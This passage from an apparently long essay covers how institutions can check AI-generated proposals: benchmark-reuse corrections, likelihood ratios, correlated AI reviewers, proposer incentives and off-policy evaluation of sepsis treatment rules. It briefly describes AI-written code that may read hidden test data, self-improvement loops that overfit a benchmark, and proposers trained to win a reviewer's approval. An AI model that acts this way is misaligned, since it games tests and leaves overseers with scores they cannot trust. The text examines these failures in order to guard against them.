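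The budget works only if the tests are valid. Code written by an AI system might read the test data while tuning the proposal, and no correction can fix a result obtained that way. Sargsyan therefore ran the tuning step in an environment without the test files, so the generated code couldn't open them even when it had the exact path. This protects only private files. A public dataset may have been in the AI system's training data, so the final test needs unpublished records.

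### Using the same test twice

A hospital gets data from new patients every day, but an agency testing a rule about pipeline accidents may have to reuse a single set of records. If an AI system keeps revising its proposed rule after seeing how it scores on those records, the rule will eventually fit their quirks, and its score will rise even if the rule is no better.

The same thing happens when developers let an AI system propose changes to itself or to another system and keep those that score better on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, identify three ways this process can promote a change that isn't an improvement. It may pick a candidate that scored best in its round by luck, run so many rounds that a false result eventually gets through, or use earlier scores to write candidates that suit the test. Standard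 corrections deal with luck and repetition, but they assume the candidates were written without knowledge of the test data.

The REUSE method limits the feedback the proposer receives. In each round the proposer submits up to K candidates, and REUSE compares each with the current system on the same hidden tasks. It counts only the tasks on which one succeeds and the other fails. A candidate that is no better than the current system should win at most half of these, so a large enough majority of wins is evidence of improvement. REUSE then reports to the proposer which candidate it promoted, if any, but not the scores.

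With so little feedback, it is possible to count everything the proposer could have learned. If REUSE has made m promotions before round t, there are C(t − 1, m) × Kᵐ possible histories of decisions, where C(t − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose which m of the earlier rounds had a promotion. For any one history, the proposer would have written the same candidates whatever the hidden tasks were, so an ordinary test is valid. REUSE makes the test strict enough to cover all the histories at once. If the total chance of ever making a false promotion is to stay below α, each comparison gets an error budget of

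α / [t(t + 1) × (m + 1)(m + 2) × C(t − 1, m) × Kᵐ⁺¹].

The budget shrinks quickly. The table gives its size when α is 5%. The last column applies if the proposer uses separate development data to pick one proposal and submits only that one.

| Round | Earlier promotions | Budget with eight candidates | Budget with one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 640 | 1 in 80 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 in 35,200 | 1 in 4,400 |
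| 10 | 1 | 1 in 7.6 million | 1 in 119,000 |

The improvement needed to meet the threshold grows slowly as the threshold gets stricter, even at 1 in 7.6 million. Suppose there are 2,000 hidden tasks and the candidate and the current system differ on a tenth of them. By the formula Sun and colleagues derive, the smallest improvement the test can reliably detect rises from about 2.7 percentage points in the first row to about 4.1 in the last. With 10,000 tasks, it rises from 1.2 to 1.8.

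REUSE was tested on a standard classification problem, with a small language model proposing changes to a program over 200 rounds. The test was run 30 times with 2,000 hidden tasks and 30 times with 10,000, and the true value of every promotion was then measured on 50,000 examples that no method had used. With 2,000 tasks, the worst of the rival methods made 89 false promotions, or 20.7% of its total. REUSE made about 270 promotions across both sizes, and none was false. Splitting the 5% evenly over all 1,600 possible comparisons also prevented false promotions, but with 2,000 tasks it improved the program by only 2.35 percentage points, against 7.02 for REUSE.

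However, the false promotions did surprisingly little damage. Promoting the top scorer in every round gave a final improvement of 7.04 points, slightly more than REUSE, even though nearly a fifth of the promotions were false. Most of the false promotions must have done little harm, or later promotions must have made up for them. Sun and colleagues also cite studies in which researchers who reused real benchmarks overfitted less than theory predicts. False promotions may be tolerable in software that a developer can easily change. They matter more to a hospital, which has to retrain its staff for each new rule and could miss harms that the test doesn't measure.

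An institution could copy the main features of REUSE without the formula. It would tell the proposer only whether a rule passed, accept one candidate at a time, and demand stronger evidence each time it reused the same records. A hospital that can test each rule on new patients doesn't need to be so strict, and an error budget like Sargsyan's would be enough.

### When a good argument is no evidence

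A proposal usually comes with a written case, and AI systems write good ones. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, explain how little this can be worth by using the likelihood ratio, which is

the chance that a sound proposal looks convincing / the chance that an unsound one looks convincing.

The updated odds that a proposal works are the prior odds multiplied by a ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the proposal works divided by its probability if the proposal doesn't. The main example is software that reconstructs what a person is seeing from a brain scan. Suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of spurious ones, because the image generator produces realistic pictures whatever the scan contains. The ratio is then 0.95 / 0.90, about 1.06. Suppose instead that the test is to use the reconstruction to pick the true image out of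 100. If genuine reconstructions succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones 1% of the time, the ratio is 90.

If the hospital's rule has a 10% chance of working, evidence with a ratio of 1.06 raises that to 10.5%, and a ratio of 90 raises it to 91%. A trial with 80% power at the 2.5% level also has a ratio, 0.8 / 0.025, or 32, and using that ratio gives the same answers as the formula for the share of proposals that work.

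A polished case used to be some evidence that a proposal was good, because people found it hard to write one for a bad idea. Once an AI system can write an equally good case for a bad rule, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the board learns nothing from the writing. Kamitani and Shirakawa use the term "phantom evidence" for the overestimate that results when readers assume a convincing result must be extremely unlikely by chance. In an illustrative case, an observer thinks the chance of a false hit is one in a million, but the generator produces one 2% of the time. If someone also picks the best of 20 attempts, the chance rises to 33%. The observer would multiply the odds by 900,000 when the right figure is 2.7.

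The facts in a written case can still be evidence. If the case cites an earlier trial of the same drug, the board can look up the trial and judge how much it should count. More explanation from the same AI system adds no evidence unless it includes information that someone can check independently.

Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend measuring how often unsound results look convincing. A hospital could have the AI system write arguments for several rules that trials have already shown to be useless, mix them with its real proposals, and count how many its reviewers approve. The test should copy the whole process, so if staff normally pick the best of 20 drafts, they should do so for the useless rules too. Such controls can be hard to build because a reviewer may remember the failed trial, but even a rough count would be better than assuming that reviewers can recognize unsound proposals.

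### Reviewers that share a model

An institution that receives too many proposals may be tempted to have other AI systems review them. Suppose an AI reviewer approves 90% of sound proposals and 20% of unsound ones. One approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound by 4.5. If five such reviewers made their mistakes independently, five approvals would multiply the odds by 4.5⁵, or about 1,800.

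Five copies of one model don't make mistakes independently. If one unsound proposal in ten contains an error that the model can't detect, all five copies will approve it. Unanimous approval then can't multiply the odds that a proposal is sound by more than 10, even with five hundred copies. Telling one copy to review as a statistician and another as a nurse probably won't help, because both still have the model's blind spots.

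AI reviewers are less reliable when the proposer runs on the same model as they do, because they are likely to miss its errors. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite evidence that AI evaluators can recognise their own output and rate it more highly. They think an AI reviewer can be a useful screen if it comes from a different family of models and has reference answers or outside information that the proposer can't control. It also has to stay out of the process used to improve the proposer, because a proposer trained to win a reviewer's approval will eventually make proposals that win approval whether or not they work.

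Human experts who trained at the same schools and read the same journals also share errors. The board would do better to count the separate sources of information behind the approvals than to count the reviewers.

### Proposers who expect to fail

The calculations so far have taken the pool of proposals as given. In practice, somebody decides what to submit, and they know the bar. The economist Aleksey Tetenov studied what happens when a proposer privately knows that an idea is worthless but would profit from its adoption. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, supposes that the proposer pays c for the test and gains b if the idea passes. A worthless idea passes with a probability equal to the significance level, so submitting it pays unless

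significance level < c / b.

Tetenov thinks many fields have a nearly unlimited supply of bad ideas. Anyone could come up with thousands of school reforms, for example, and some would pass a test by luck. An institution that sets its level below c / b never has to sort through bad ideas, because nobody gains by submitting them. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016) estimates the ratio at around 15% for an average final-phase drug trial. On this argument alone, the FDA's 2.5% is stricter than it needs to be for the average drug.

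The ratio varies greatly between drugs. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a $10 million trial with a 5% significance level. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million by running the trial, so it doesn't. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million. If there are then 20 useless drugs for every good one and the trial has 80% power, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless. Lowering the significance level to 0.5% makes testing a useless drug unprofitable again.

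Deterring companies that know their drug is useless isn't quite enough, because most are unsure. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, extended the argument to them. A company that expects at least to break even must think its overall chance of approval is c / b or more. Useless drugs can contribute no more than the significance level to that chance. If companies' beliefs are accurate, the share of approved drugs that are useless is therefore at most

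significance level × b / c.

Setting the level at a quarter of c / b keeps the share below 25%. The regulator doesn't need its own prior for this, because it can infer from the company's willingness to pay for a trial that the drug is a reasonable bet. Companies don't have to be right about each drug, as long as they don't lose money on trials overall.

Bates and colleagues applied this to the two-trials rule, assuming that the trials together cost $50 million. The share of approved drugs that are useless is at most 1.25% for drugs that would earn $1 billion and 12.5% for drugs that would earn $10 billion. For a drug worth $100 billion, even two trials don't guarantee any limit on that share. They conclude that the FDA should loosen the standard for ordinary drugs and be wary of extremely profitable ones. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), which accounts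 for companies' attitudes to risk, also suggests a looser standard for less lucrative drugs.

The single-trial default of 2026 looks weaker by this measure. If one trial at the 2.5% level costs $50 million, a useless drug is worth testing if approval would bring in more than $2 billion. But the model leaves out some other deterrents. The FDA also asks for confirmatory evidence, insurers may refuse to pay for a doubtful drug, and patients can sue.

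### When proposing costs almost nothing

Drug companies pay for their own trials, but an AI-generated policy may cost its proposer almost nothing, especially if the institution pays for the test. Suppose a vendor can draft a treatment rule for $100, the hospital network pays for the trial, and adoption would earn the vendor $1 million. The significance level would have to be below 0.01% to deter the vendor from submitting worthless rules. At 2.5%, each worthless rule is worth about $25,000 to the vendor on average, so the vendor would profit from submitting as many as the network will accept.

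This also limits the use of the loose standard that did best in the hospital example. Adopting a rule after any positive result would pass half of all rules that make no difference. That was acceptable when the board had one rule with an even chance of working. If vendors could submit rules for free, the same standard would attract worthless ones until a submitted rule's chance of working fell far below even.

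The network could demand a result at the 0.01% level, but the trial would have to grow to about 75,000 patients per arm to avoid rejecting good rules along with bad ones. Raising the cost of proposing makes more sense. If the vendor had to pay $100,000 towards the trial, c / b would be 10%, and the usual 2.5% level would both deter worthless rules and keep their share of adoptions below 25%. A small company with a good rule might be unable to afford that, so the network could refund the money if the rule passes, or limit each vendor to one submission a year.

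Bates and colleagues suggest controlling the reward too. Under what they call a statistical contract, the proposer pays to enter, and the strength of its evidence caps what it can earn. The institution sets the cap so that a worthless product earns, on average, no more than the entry cost. A vendor that paid $100,000 and faced a 2.5% test could earn at most $4 million from passing. Stronger evidence could bring a larger reward, as long as a worthless product's average earnings still didn't exceed the entry cost. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the framework to adaptive experiments.

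Costs also affect how to treat a batch of proposals. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find that a regulator should correct for the number of hypotheses to the extent that the researcher's costs don't rise with that number. If a vendor can test 20 rules on one set of records for the cost of testing one, something like the Bonferroni correction is right. If it pays for 20 separate trials, no correction is needed under the incentive argument, because the vendor has paid for each chance of a false positive. The best of those 20 results will still overstate how well that rule works.

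These models work best when the proposer's gain is a sum of money. A department that drafts rules with its own AI system sells nothing, but its leaders may have promised results, and the value of keeping that promise is hard to measure in money. The leaders don't pay for the drafting or suffer the consequences of a bad rule, so charging a fee would be pointless. Limiting the number of proposals, or having someone outside the department judge them, would work better.

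### What a good record is worth

Evidence about a particular AI system can reverse all these arguments for a stricter bar. If most of its earlier proposals worked, the next one has a high prior probability of working. At a prior of 60%, a proposal that passes one ordinary trial has a 98% chance of working, so a second trial would add little. In the hospital example, 60% would even exceed the 56% the board needed to make a permanent change without waiting for a trial.

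A record of passed tests needs adjusting, because some useless proposals pass and some good ones fail. If every proposal faced a similar test, the share that really work is roughly

(share that passed − significance level) / (power − significance level).

Suppose the network has tested 20 of the AI system's rules at the 2.5% level with 80% power, and five passed. That 25% pass rate implies that about 29% of the rules work. With only 20 rules tested, the margin of error on that estimate runs from about 8% to 60%, so the doctor and the engineer could still disagree, though the engineer would have to lower the estimate of 80%.

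The count has to include every rule the network tested, since a list of successes could come from any number of attempts. It also has to cover similar work, because success at scheduling operations is a weak reason to trust a system's advice on drug doses. A system's record may no longer apply after its developer updates it. People may also submit worse proposals once the test is easy than they did when it was strict and expensive, so an institution that lowers the bar should keep testing a random sample in full.

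Checking a proposal directly is better than relying on its author's record. The clearest case is a machine-checked proof, in which a computer program verifies every step of a mathematical argument. A false statement can't pass a sound checker, so the chance that an unsound proof looks convincing is zero, and the likelihood ratio has no upper limit. It then doesn't matter whether an AI system wrote the proof, how many failed attempts it made, or how much its developer stood to gain. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that the formal statement may still not capture what people meant, the checker may have a bug, and the proof may rest on doubtful assumptions.

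Sargsyan's paper includes a machine-checked proof that its error budget limits false discoveries, but the proof depends on four conditions that the working software must meet. The software's design enforces some of these conditions, but the evidence for others is partly experimental.

A hospital could use the same approach for parts of a treatment rule. Software can verify that the rule never exceeds the maximum safe dose and always gives an answer, whatever the patient's readings. If both checks pass, the board doesn't need a trial to settle those points. A proof can't establish that patients will live longer under the rule, because that depends on how their bodies respond.

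Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a drug developer, apply this reasoning to medicines in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*. They want the FDA to identify the uncertainty each requirement is supposed to resolve, and to accept other evidence that resolves it equally well. They argue for less testing of biosimilars, which are near copies of complex biological drugs, because laboratory methods can often compare a copy with the original so closely that another trial in patients would add little. But they would require a real trial for a drug aimed at a target that nobody has tested in people, however confident the AI system's prediction is.

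### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug of this second type. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills people within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026), which developed the drug, used AI both to choose the protein it blocks and to design the molecule. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the work took roughly 18 months from identifying the target to naming a candidate drug. Insilico Medicine puts the usual time for early discovery at two and a half to four years.

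After that, rentosertib went through the same stages as any other drug. Researchers first gave it to 78 healthy volunteers to check its safety, then ran a randomised trial in 71 patients at 22 sites in China. After 12 weeks, patients on 60 mg once a day could breathe out 98.4 ml more air on average than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 ml less. This evidence is promising but weak, because the 71 patients were split between a placebo and three dosing schedules, with about 18 in each group, and the company's headline figure comes from only one of those schedules. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review of research on the disease, still treats the drug's efficacy as unconfirmed.

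The final-phase trial will enrol 320 patients and follow them for 52 weeks. It is randomised, double-blind and placebo-controlled, a design that Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, calls "surprisingly traditional". Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI speeds up the work before human trials, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The company expects initial results by December 2029 and hopes for approval by September 2030.

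The drug's AI origin has not changed the bar. That seems right, because drug trials already guard against most of the problems that AI makes worse. Insilico has to pay for an expensive trial, which gives it good reason not to submit drugs it expects to fail. The trial uses new patients, whose data did not influence the choice of molecule or dose, and a regulator with no stake in the company will judge the result. A hospital that tests its own AI system's rule on old records has none of these protections, and would have to add them before it could ignore where the rule came from.

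## Testing a proposal on past records and in simulation

The hospital network has patients for fewer than two trials a year, but it can test any number of AI-generated rules on its old records without putting anyone at risk. Most treatment rules that software learns from patient records are never tested any other way. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies published since 2016 on such rules. Researchers tested the rule on patients in three of the studies, in a simulator in two, and only on past records in the other 45.

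### How off-policy evaluation works

Records show what happened to patients under the treatment they received, but not what would have happened under the new rule. Importance sampling, the most common form of off-policy evaluation, estimates those outcomes from patients whom doctors happened to treat as the rule would have. It gives these patients more weight so that they also represent similar patients who were treated differently.

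The analyst starts with each patient's condition, treatment and outcome, and estimates how often doctors chose that treatment for patients in that condition. Each record then gets a weight:

weight = probability that the new rule chooses the treatment / probability that doctors chose it.

The estimate for the new rule is the weighted average of the outcomes, which is the sum of weight × outcome divided by the sum of the weights.

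Suppose doctors treated 1,000 patients, of whom 257 (25.7%) died. They gave a drug to 260 of the 1,000, mostly severe cases. An AI system proposes giving it to every patient.

| | Patients | Given the drug | Deaths among those given it | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 600 | 60 | 6 | 1 / 0.1 = 10 |
| Severe cases | 400 | 200 | 80 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |

Of the 260 patients who got the drug, 86 died, or 33%, which makes it look harmful. The weights correct for the excess of severe cases:

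(10 × 6 + 2 × 80) / (10 × 60 + 2 × 200) = 220 / 1,000 = 22%.

The rule now seems to save lives, but the evidence is weaker than 1,000 records would usually provide. The 740 patients who didn't get the drug have a weight of zero, and the 60 mild cases who did get it have most of the total weight. Statisticians measure this loss of information by the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000² / 6,800, or about 147 patients. Four more deaths among those 60 mild cases would eliminate the apparent benefit.

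The loss is far worse when a rule makes a series of decisions, because the weights for each decision multiply. If the rule names exactly one treatment at each decision, a patient whose doctor disagrees with it even once drops out of the calculation. The table shows how many of 10,000 patients would remain if doctors agreed with the rule equally often at every decision.

| Agreement at each decision | After 1 decision | After 10 decisions | After 24 decisions |
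|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 3,487 | 798 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 1,074 | 47 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 10 | 0 |

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke patients, reports an analysis in which 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21%. A common rule of thumb is at least 10%. The largest weight was 980 trillion.

Analysts can cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it. They can also combine the weights with a model that predicts outcomes, an approach called doubly robust estimation. In the stroke study, an estimate that did both differed by 0.055 from one that used only a predictive model, exceeding the researchers' limit of 0.02. The gap fell to 0.007 once they adjusted their measure of success for confounding. Agreement between two methods is a useful check on the calculation, but both can be wrong if the records lack something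 important.

### The factor nobody recorded

Importance sampling assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome, because the weights can correct only for factors in the records. In the drug example, they could correct for severity because it was recorded.

A small omission from the records could account for the whole benefit in the hospital example. Suppose the records don't mention frailty, and 10% of the network's patients are frail. If 14% of frail patients and 4% of the others die, the overall death rate is 5.0%, as it is now. If only 5% of the patients whom doctors happened to treat as the new rule advises were frail, their death rate would be 4.5%, the rate the AI system predicted, even if the rule made no difference. Ten times as many records would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

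In intensive care, one such factor is the decision to stop trying to save a patient. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that doctors often withdraw blood-pressure drugs because a dying patient is moving to comfort care, but the records it discusses don't label these cases. The software's data show only a very sick patient, a falling dose and a death. If the software learns to copy doctors, it may learn to withdraw the drug from patients who could recover, and the usual measure of accuracy won't reveal the mistake because the copy matches the records. A test that compares doses could lead researchers to the opposite mistake of crediting higher doses with saving patients who were never going to receive comfort care.

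The assumption is much safer when software made the past decisions. If a website chose its advertisements by a known formula with some randomness, its operators can look up the probability of each choice and everything the choice depended on. Hospitals have to estimate how doctors chose, and doctors can see things that never reach the record.

### Changing only when the lower bound is better

Even with good records, a new rule can look better by luck. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, proposed replacing the old rule only if a cautious estimate of the new one is at least as good. The user chooses a minimum performance, normally that of the old rule, and an acceptable chance of error, such as 5%. The method then works as follows:

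1. It sets aside a fifth of the records for designing a new rule and keeps the rest for testing.
2. It uses the first set to find one candidate that it expects to perform well and pass the test.
3. It calculates the candidate's weighted outcomes on the test records and finds a lower confidence bound, a figure that the candidate's true performance should exceed 95% of the time.
4. If the bound reaches the minimum, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old rule stays.

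The drug in the earlier example would fail. Its estimated death rate of 22% has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. Because a lower death rate is better, the cautious figure is the upper bound, 22 + 1.645 × 2.7 ≈ 26.4%, which is worse than the current rate of 25.7%. With ten times as many records and the same proportions, the upper bound would be about 23.4%, and the drug would pass.

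How much data is needed depends on how the analyst calculates the bound. Thomas and colleagues tried three ways on a standard exercise in which software learns to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The strictest makes no doubtful statistical assumptions and needed 900 recorded attempts to find an improvement, or 400 with a refinement that kept the new rule close to the old one. A bound based on resampling the data could find one with as few as 50, though it can exceed the stated error rate. Across their three test problems, the method wrongly approved a rule less than 0.6% of the time, under the 5% they allowed.

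That refinement is useful for institutions too. A rule that departs only partly from past practice matches more of the records, so the same data can provide more evidence about it. A hospital could ask its AI system for a modest change that the records can support instead of the best rule the system can find.

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applies the same principle to several candidates, picking the one with the highest lower bound and keeping the current rule if no bound beats it. Repeating the search still adds to the risk of approving a bad rule. Thomas and colleagues originally wrote that the chance of ever doing so was at most twice the chance in one round, however many rounds there were. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*, corrected this limit to the number of rounds times the chance in one round. At 5%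 per round, the limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing.

The guarantee also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, and it covers only errors due to chance. A hospital whose records omit frailty could be 95% confident of a benefit that doesn't exist. The hospital board had good reason to accept weak statistical evidence from a randomised trial, where chance was almost the only possible source of error, but it has less reason to accept equally weak evidence from old records.

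### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, describes the best-known early attempt to learn sepsis treatment from patient records. The system, called the AI Clinician, recommended doses of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. It analysed the records of 96,000 US patients, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. Komorowski and colleagues reported that the value of its choices was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians' choices, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its advice.

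Jeter and colleagues replied in 2019 that in their own, smaller reconstruction, the same kind of evaluation usually scored a policy of never using any drugs higher than the doctors' treatment. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explained that the only patients whose records match a no-drug policy are those who never needed drugs, so the method was scoring the healthiest patients. They argued that this couldn't explain the AI Clinician's own score, because the AI Clinician recommended more of the blood-pressure drugs than doctors gave.

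That is a fair defence against the specific charge, but the test can still rate a dangerous policy above ordinary care. Komorowski and colleagues had tried to prevent this by limiting the system to treatments that doctors used fairly often. In 513 of the 750 patient conditions it distinguished, more than 5% of patients had received the treatment it recommended. In the other 237, no more than 5% had. The patients' records averaged about 14 four-hour blocks. If doctors had agreed with the system half the time, independently at each block, only about one patient in 16,000 would have received the recommended treatment throughout, or about six of the 96,000.

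Other studies found similar problems. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) tested four modern forms of importance sampling on sepsis records and judged such methods unreliable for that problem. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, draws on more than 17,000 evaluations with a public sepsis dataset. The algorithms' ranking depended heavily on how researchers defined the problem and scored the results, and random treatment sometimes beat the learned rules.

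Komorowski and colleagues said in 2019 that their system was "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment and would need prospective testing. They later planned to run it at bedsides in four intensive care units, according to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* reproduces the trial's registry entry, which lists a target of 64 participants, an unknown status and no update since February 2023.

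### The vasopressin rule

The 2025 OVISS study of when to start vasopressin is stronger. Kalimouttou and colleagues used the records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals, and their rule made one simple decision each hour, whether to start the drug. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients instead of 31%, and the odds ratio for death when care matched the rule was 0.81 (confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

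They also tested whether their method would find benefits where none existed. Following the rule should not predict whether a death falls in an odd-numbered or even-numbered hour, and they found that it didn't. When they replaced the rule with a crude one, always starting vasopressin two hours after shock began, they found no benefit.

However, the rule departs so far from practice that few patients received exactly what it advised. Among the 2,362 patients for whom both the rule and the doctors chose vasopressin, only 338 (14%) started it in the hour the rule recommended. So little overlap can produce extreme weights, which the researchers capped. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for intensive-care doctors, notes that readers can't judge the bias from capping without knowing how many weights it changed. The review also says that the method gives little weight to cases where the rule and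 the doctors disagreed, which are often the difficult ones where advice would help most.

The result was sensitive to choices with no obviously right answer. The benefit was no longer statistically significant when the researchers grouped the data into two-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks, or when they gave each part of the reward equal weight. When they made the software value later outcomes slightly less, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, with a margin of error that included no effect. These findings make the original odds ratio of 0.81 less convincing, though they don't show that the rule fails.

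Besides the 20-point penalty for death, the reward gave a point for each hour of survival. The Bottom Line calculates that a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours would therefore score the same as one who died there after 44. The odds ratio is more informative than the reward score because it measures mortality directly.

Another result deserves some suspicion. Care that matched the rule was associated with less than half the odds of needing a machine to replace kidney function (odds ratio 0.47). Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that vasopressin may help the kidneys by raising the pressure at which they filter blood. But earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found little improvement in kidney problems, according to The Bottom Line. The rule may have identified the right time to give the drug, as its developers hope, or patients whose care matched it may have been healthier in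 ways the records missed. More records of the same kind can't show which explanation is correct.

Kalimouttou and colleagues found that the rule did better than simpler ones, such as starting vasopressin when the dose of norepinephrine passes 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Murray and colleagues object that these simpler rules start the drug too late to be a useful comparison, and suggest a threshold of 0.25. If such a simple rule did as well, a hospital could get the benefit without the software.

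### Errors that the test shares

Hospitals record events at irregular times, but most learning software is designed for data at regular intervals, so researchers divide each stay into blocks of time and average the data in each. This can put events in the wrong order. Suppose a nurse starts a drug at 1 p.m. and the patient's blood pressure recovers by 3 p.m. If the patient's condition and the treatment decision are both taken from a block that runs from noon to 4 p.m., the software learns that doctors give the drug to patients whose pressure is already recovering. The block includes readings taken after the decision, which won't be available when the software is used at the bedside.

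Frost and colleagues cite recent research showing that taking the patient's condition and the treatment from the same block carries a significant risk of this error. Of the 50 studies they reviewed, 43 divided records into regular intervals, though that count doesn't show how many made the error. Testing a rule on records from other hospitals protects against the quirks of one hospital. But if researchers prepare those records in the same way, they contain the same error, and a wrong rule can pass the test even at hundreds of hospitals.

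The obvious repair, taking the patient's condition from the previous block, can cause a different error. Frost and colleagues studied 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin drips. Nurses and doctors typically adjusted the insulin within 14 minutes of a high blood-sugar reading, so the reading and the response usually fell in the same block. The repair makes the software treat the reading as a result of the adjustment that the reading had prompted. This reversed the order of more than 70% of such pairs.

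To see how much harm this did, Frost and colleagues used a diabetes simulator, where they could compare the test's predictions with the simulated results. Every rule the software learned from four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions it learned from. The test on past records, which used the same blocks, predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the rules achieved. When the software learned from records with their original timing, its best rules beat the simulated clinician, and the test predicted their performance fairly well.

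Vaidya also wrote The Bottom Line's review of OVISS, with help from Frost, so the two critiques aren't independent. But *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) also found that block length affects results, and that one- or two-hour blocks gave the best and most stable rules overall. Sepsis research has usually used four-hour blocks.

### What a simulation can establish

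An institution can use a simulator to test a rule on invented cases, including cases too dangerous to try on people. How much the results mean depends on the source of the simulator's assumptions about cause and effect. The UVA/Padova simulator, which Frost and colleagues used, models how the body handles sugar and insulin in patients with type 1 diabetes. The FDA accepts its results in place of animal studies before human trials of products such as an artificial pancreas, whose software adjusts insulin automatically.

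The FDA has gone further with medical imaging. *Automating FDA Regulation* (Marks, 2022) describes a 2018 study in which the agency used images of 2,986 virtual patients to predict how well a new form of breast imaging would work. The people who run such studies say the simulations can support similar decisions to clinical trials at a fraction of the cost. Marks, a law professor, accepts that simulation could spare volunteers some risk, but worries that it lowers the standard of proof and can hide a company's influence inside a model that outsiders can't inspect.

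I think simulation deserves more trust for imaging than for sepsis. Physicists understand how X-rays pass through tissue, and engineers can measure a scanner's behaviour separately. Nobody has a comparable account of septic shock, so a sepsis simulator has to learn from patient records, and it lacks any information they leave out.

The AI Clinician shows how a simulator can look more reliable than it is. Its developers generated 2.5 million virtual patient histories, in which 22.47% of patients died, compared with 22.5% in the real data. But the virtual patients received the treatments that doctors tend to choose, so the match shows that the model can reproduce ordinary care, which the records contain. It is little evidence of what would happen under the AI system's doses.

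Simulation is better at revealing a rule's flaws than at showing that it works. If a dosing rule lets virtual patients' blood sugar fall dangerously low whenever a nurse is an hour late, its developers should fix the rule before anyone tries it on a ward. If nothing goes wrong in the simulation, the rule may still fail for a reason the simulator's designers never thought of.

### Acting on this evidence alone

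For a rule like the hospital's, these tests can justify rejecting a proposal, asking for a more modest version or choosing it for a trial. They usually can't justify adopting it, because the promised benefit is half a percentage point and a small unrecorded difference between patients could produce an apparent benefit of that size.

Before reading an estimate, the board can ask for the effective sample size, the number of patients who received what the rule advises, and the results under other reasonable time blocks and rewards. It should also see the score for an absurd policy, such as treating nobody. If that policy scores well, the board can stop without reading the estimate.

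Adopting a proposal on past records alone is reasonable when software made the earlier decisions, the records contain everything it used, and mistakes are easy to reverse. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) addresses such a case, in which an operator must decide how many answers a language model should write before returning the one that scores best. The method raises the number above one only if the lower confidence bound on the improvement is above zero, and otherwise leaves the system unchanged. A transport agency could use similar evidence to change the order in which software sends routine reminders, but not to rewrite a pipeline safety rule.

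An institution can also measure how reliable its past-records test is by applying it to questions that randomised trials have already answered. The hospital could check whether its records would have led it to recommend tight control of blood sugar, which a large trial found to be harmful, and do the same for other treatments. Suppose the test gives a favourable result for 80% of the treatments that work and 40% of those that don't. A favourable result then doubles the odds that a new rule works, which raises a prior of 50% to 67% and a sceptic's prior of 10% to 18%. If the test instead gives a favourable result for 70% of the treatments that don't work, that result raises the 50% prior only to 53%.

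## Testing a proposal in live use

Past records can help the hospital board choose which of the AI system's rules to test, but they can't show how well a rule works when blood results arrive late, or what doctors do when it contradicts them. An institution can learn this only by running the proposal on current cases. It can run the proposal without acting on its output, introduce it at some sites before others, or assign people or sites to it at random.

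### Running the proposal silently

In silent running, the AI system makes a recommendation for every real case, but staff don't act on it. The institution then compares the recommendations with what happened under established practice.

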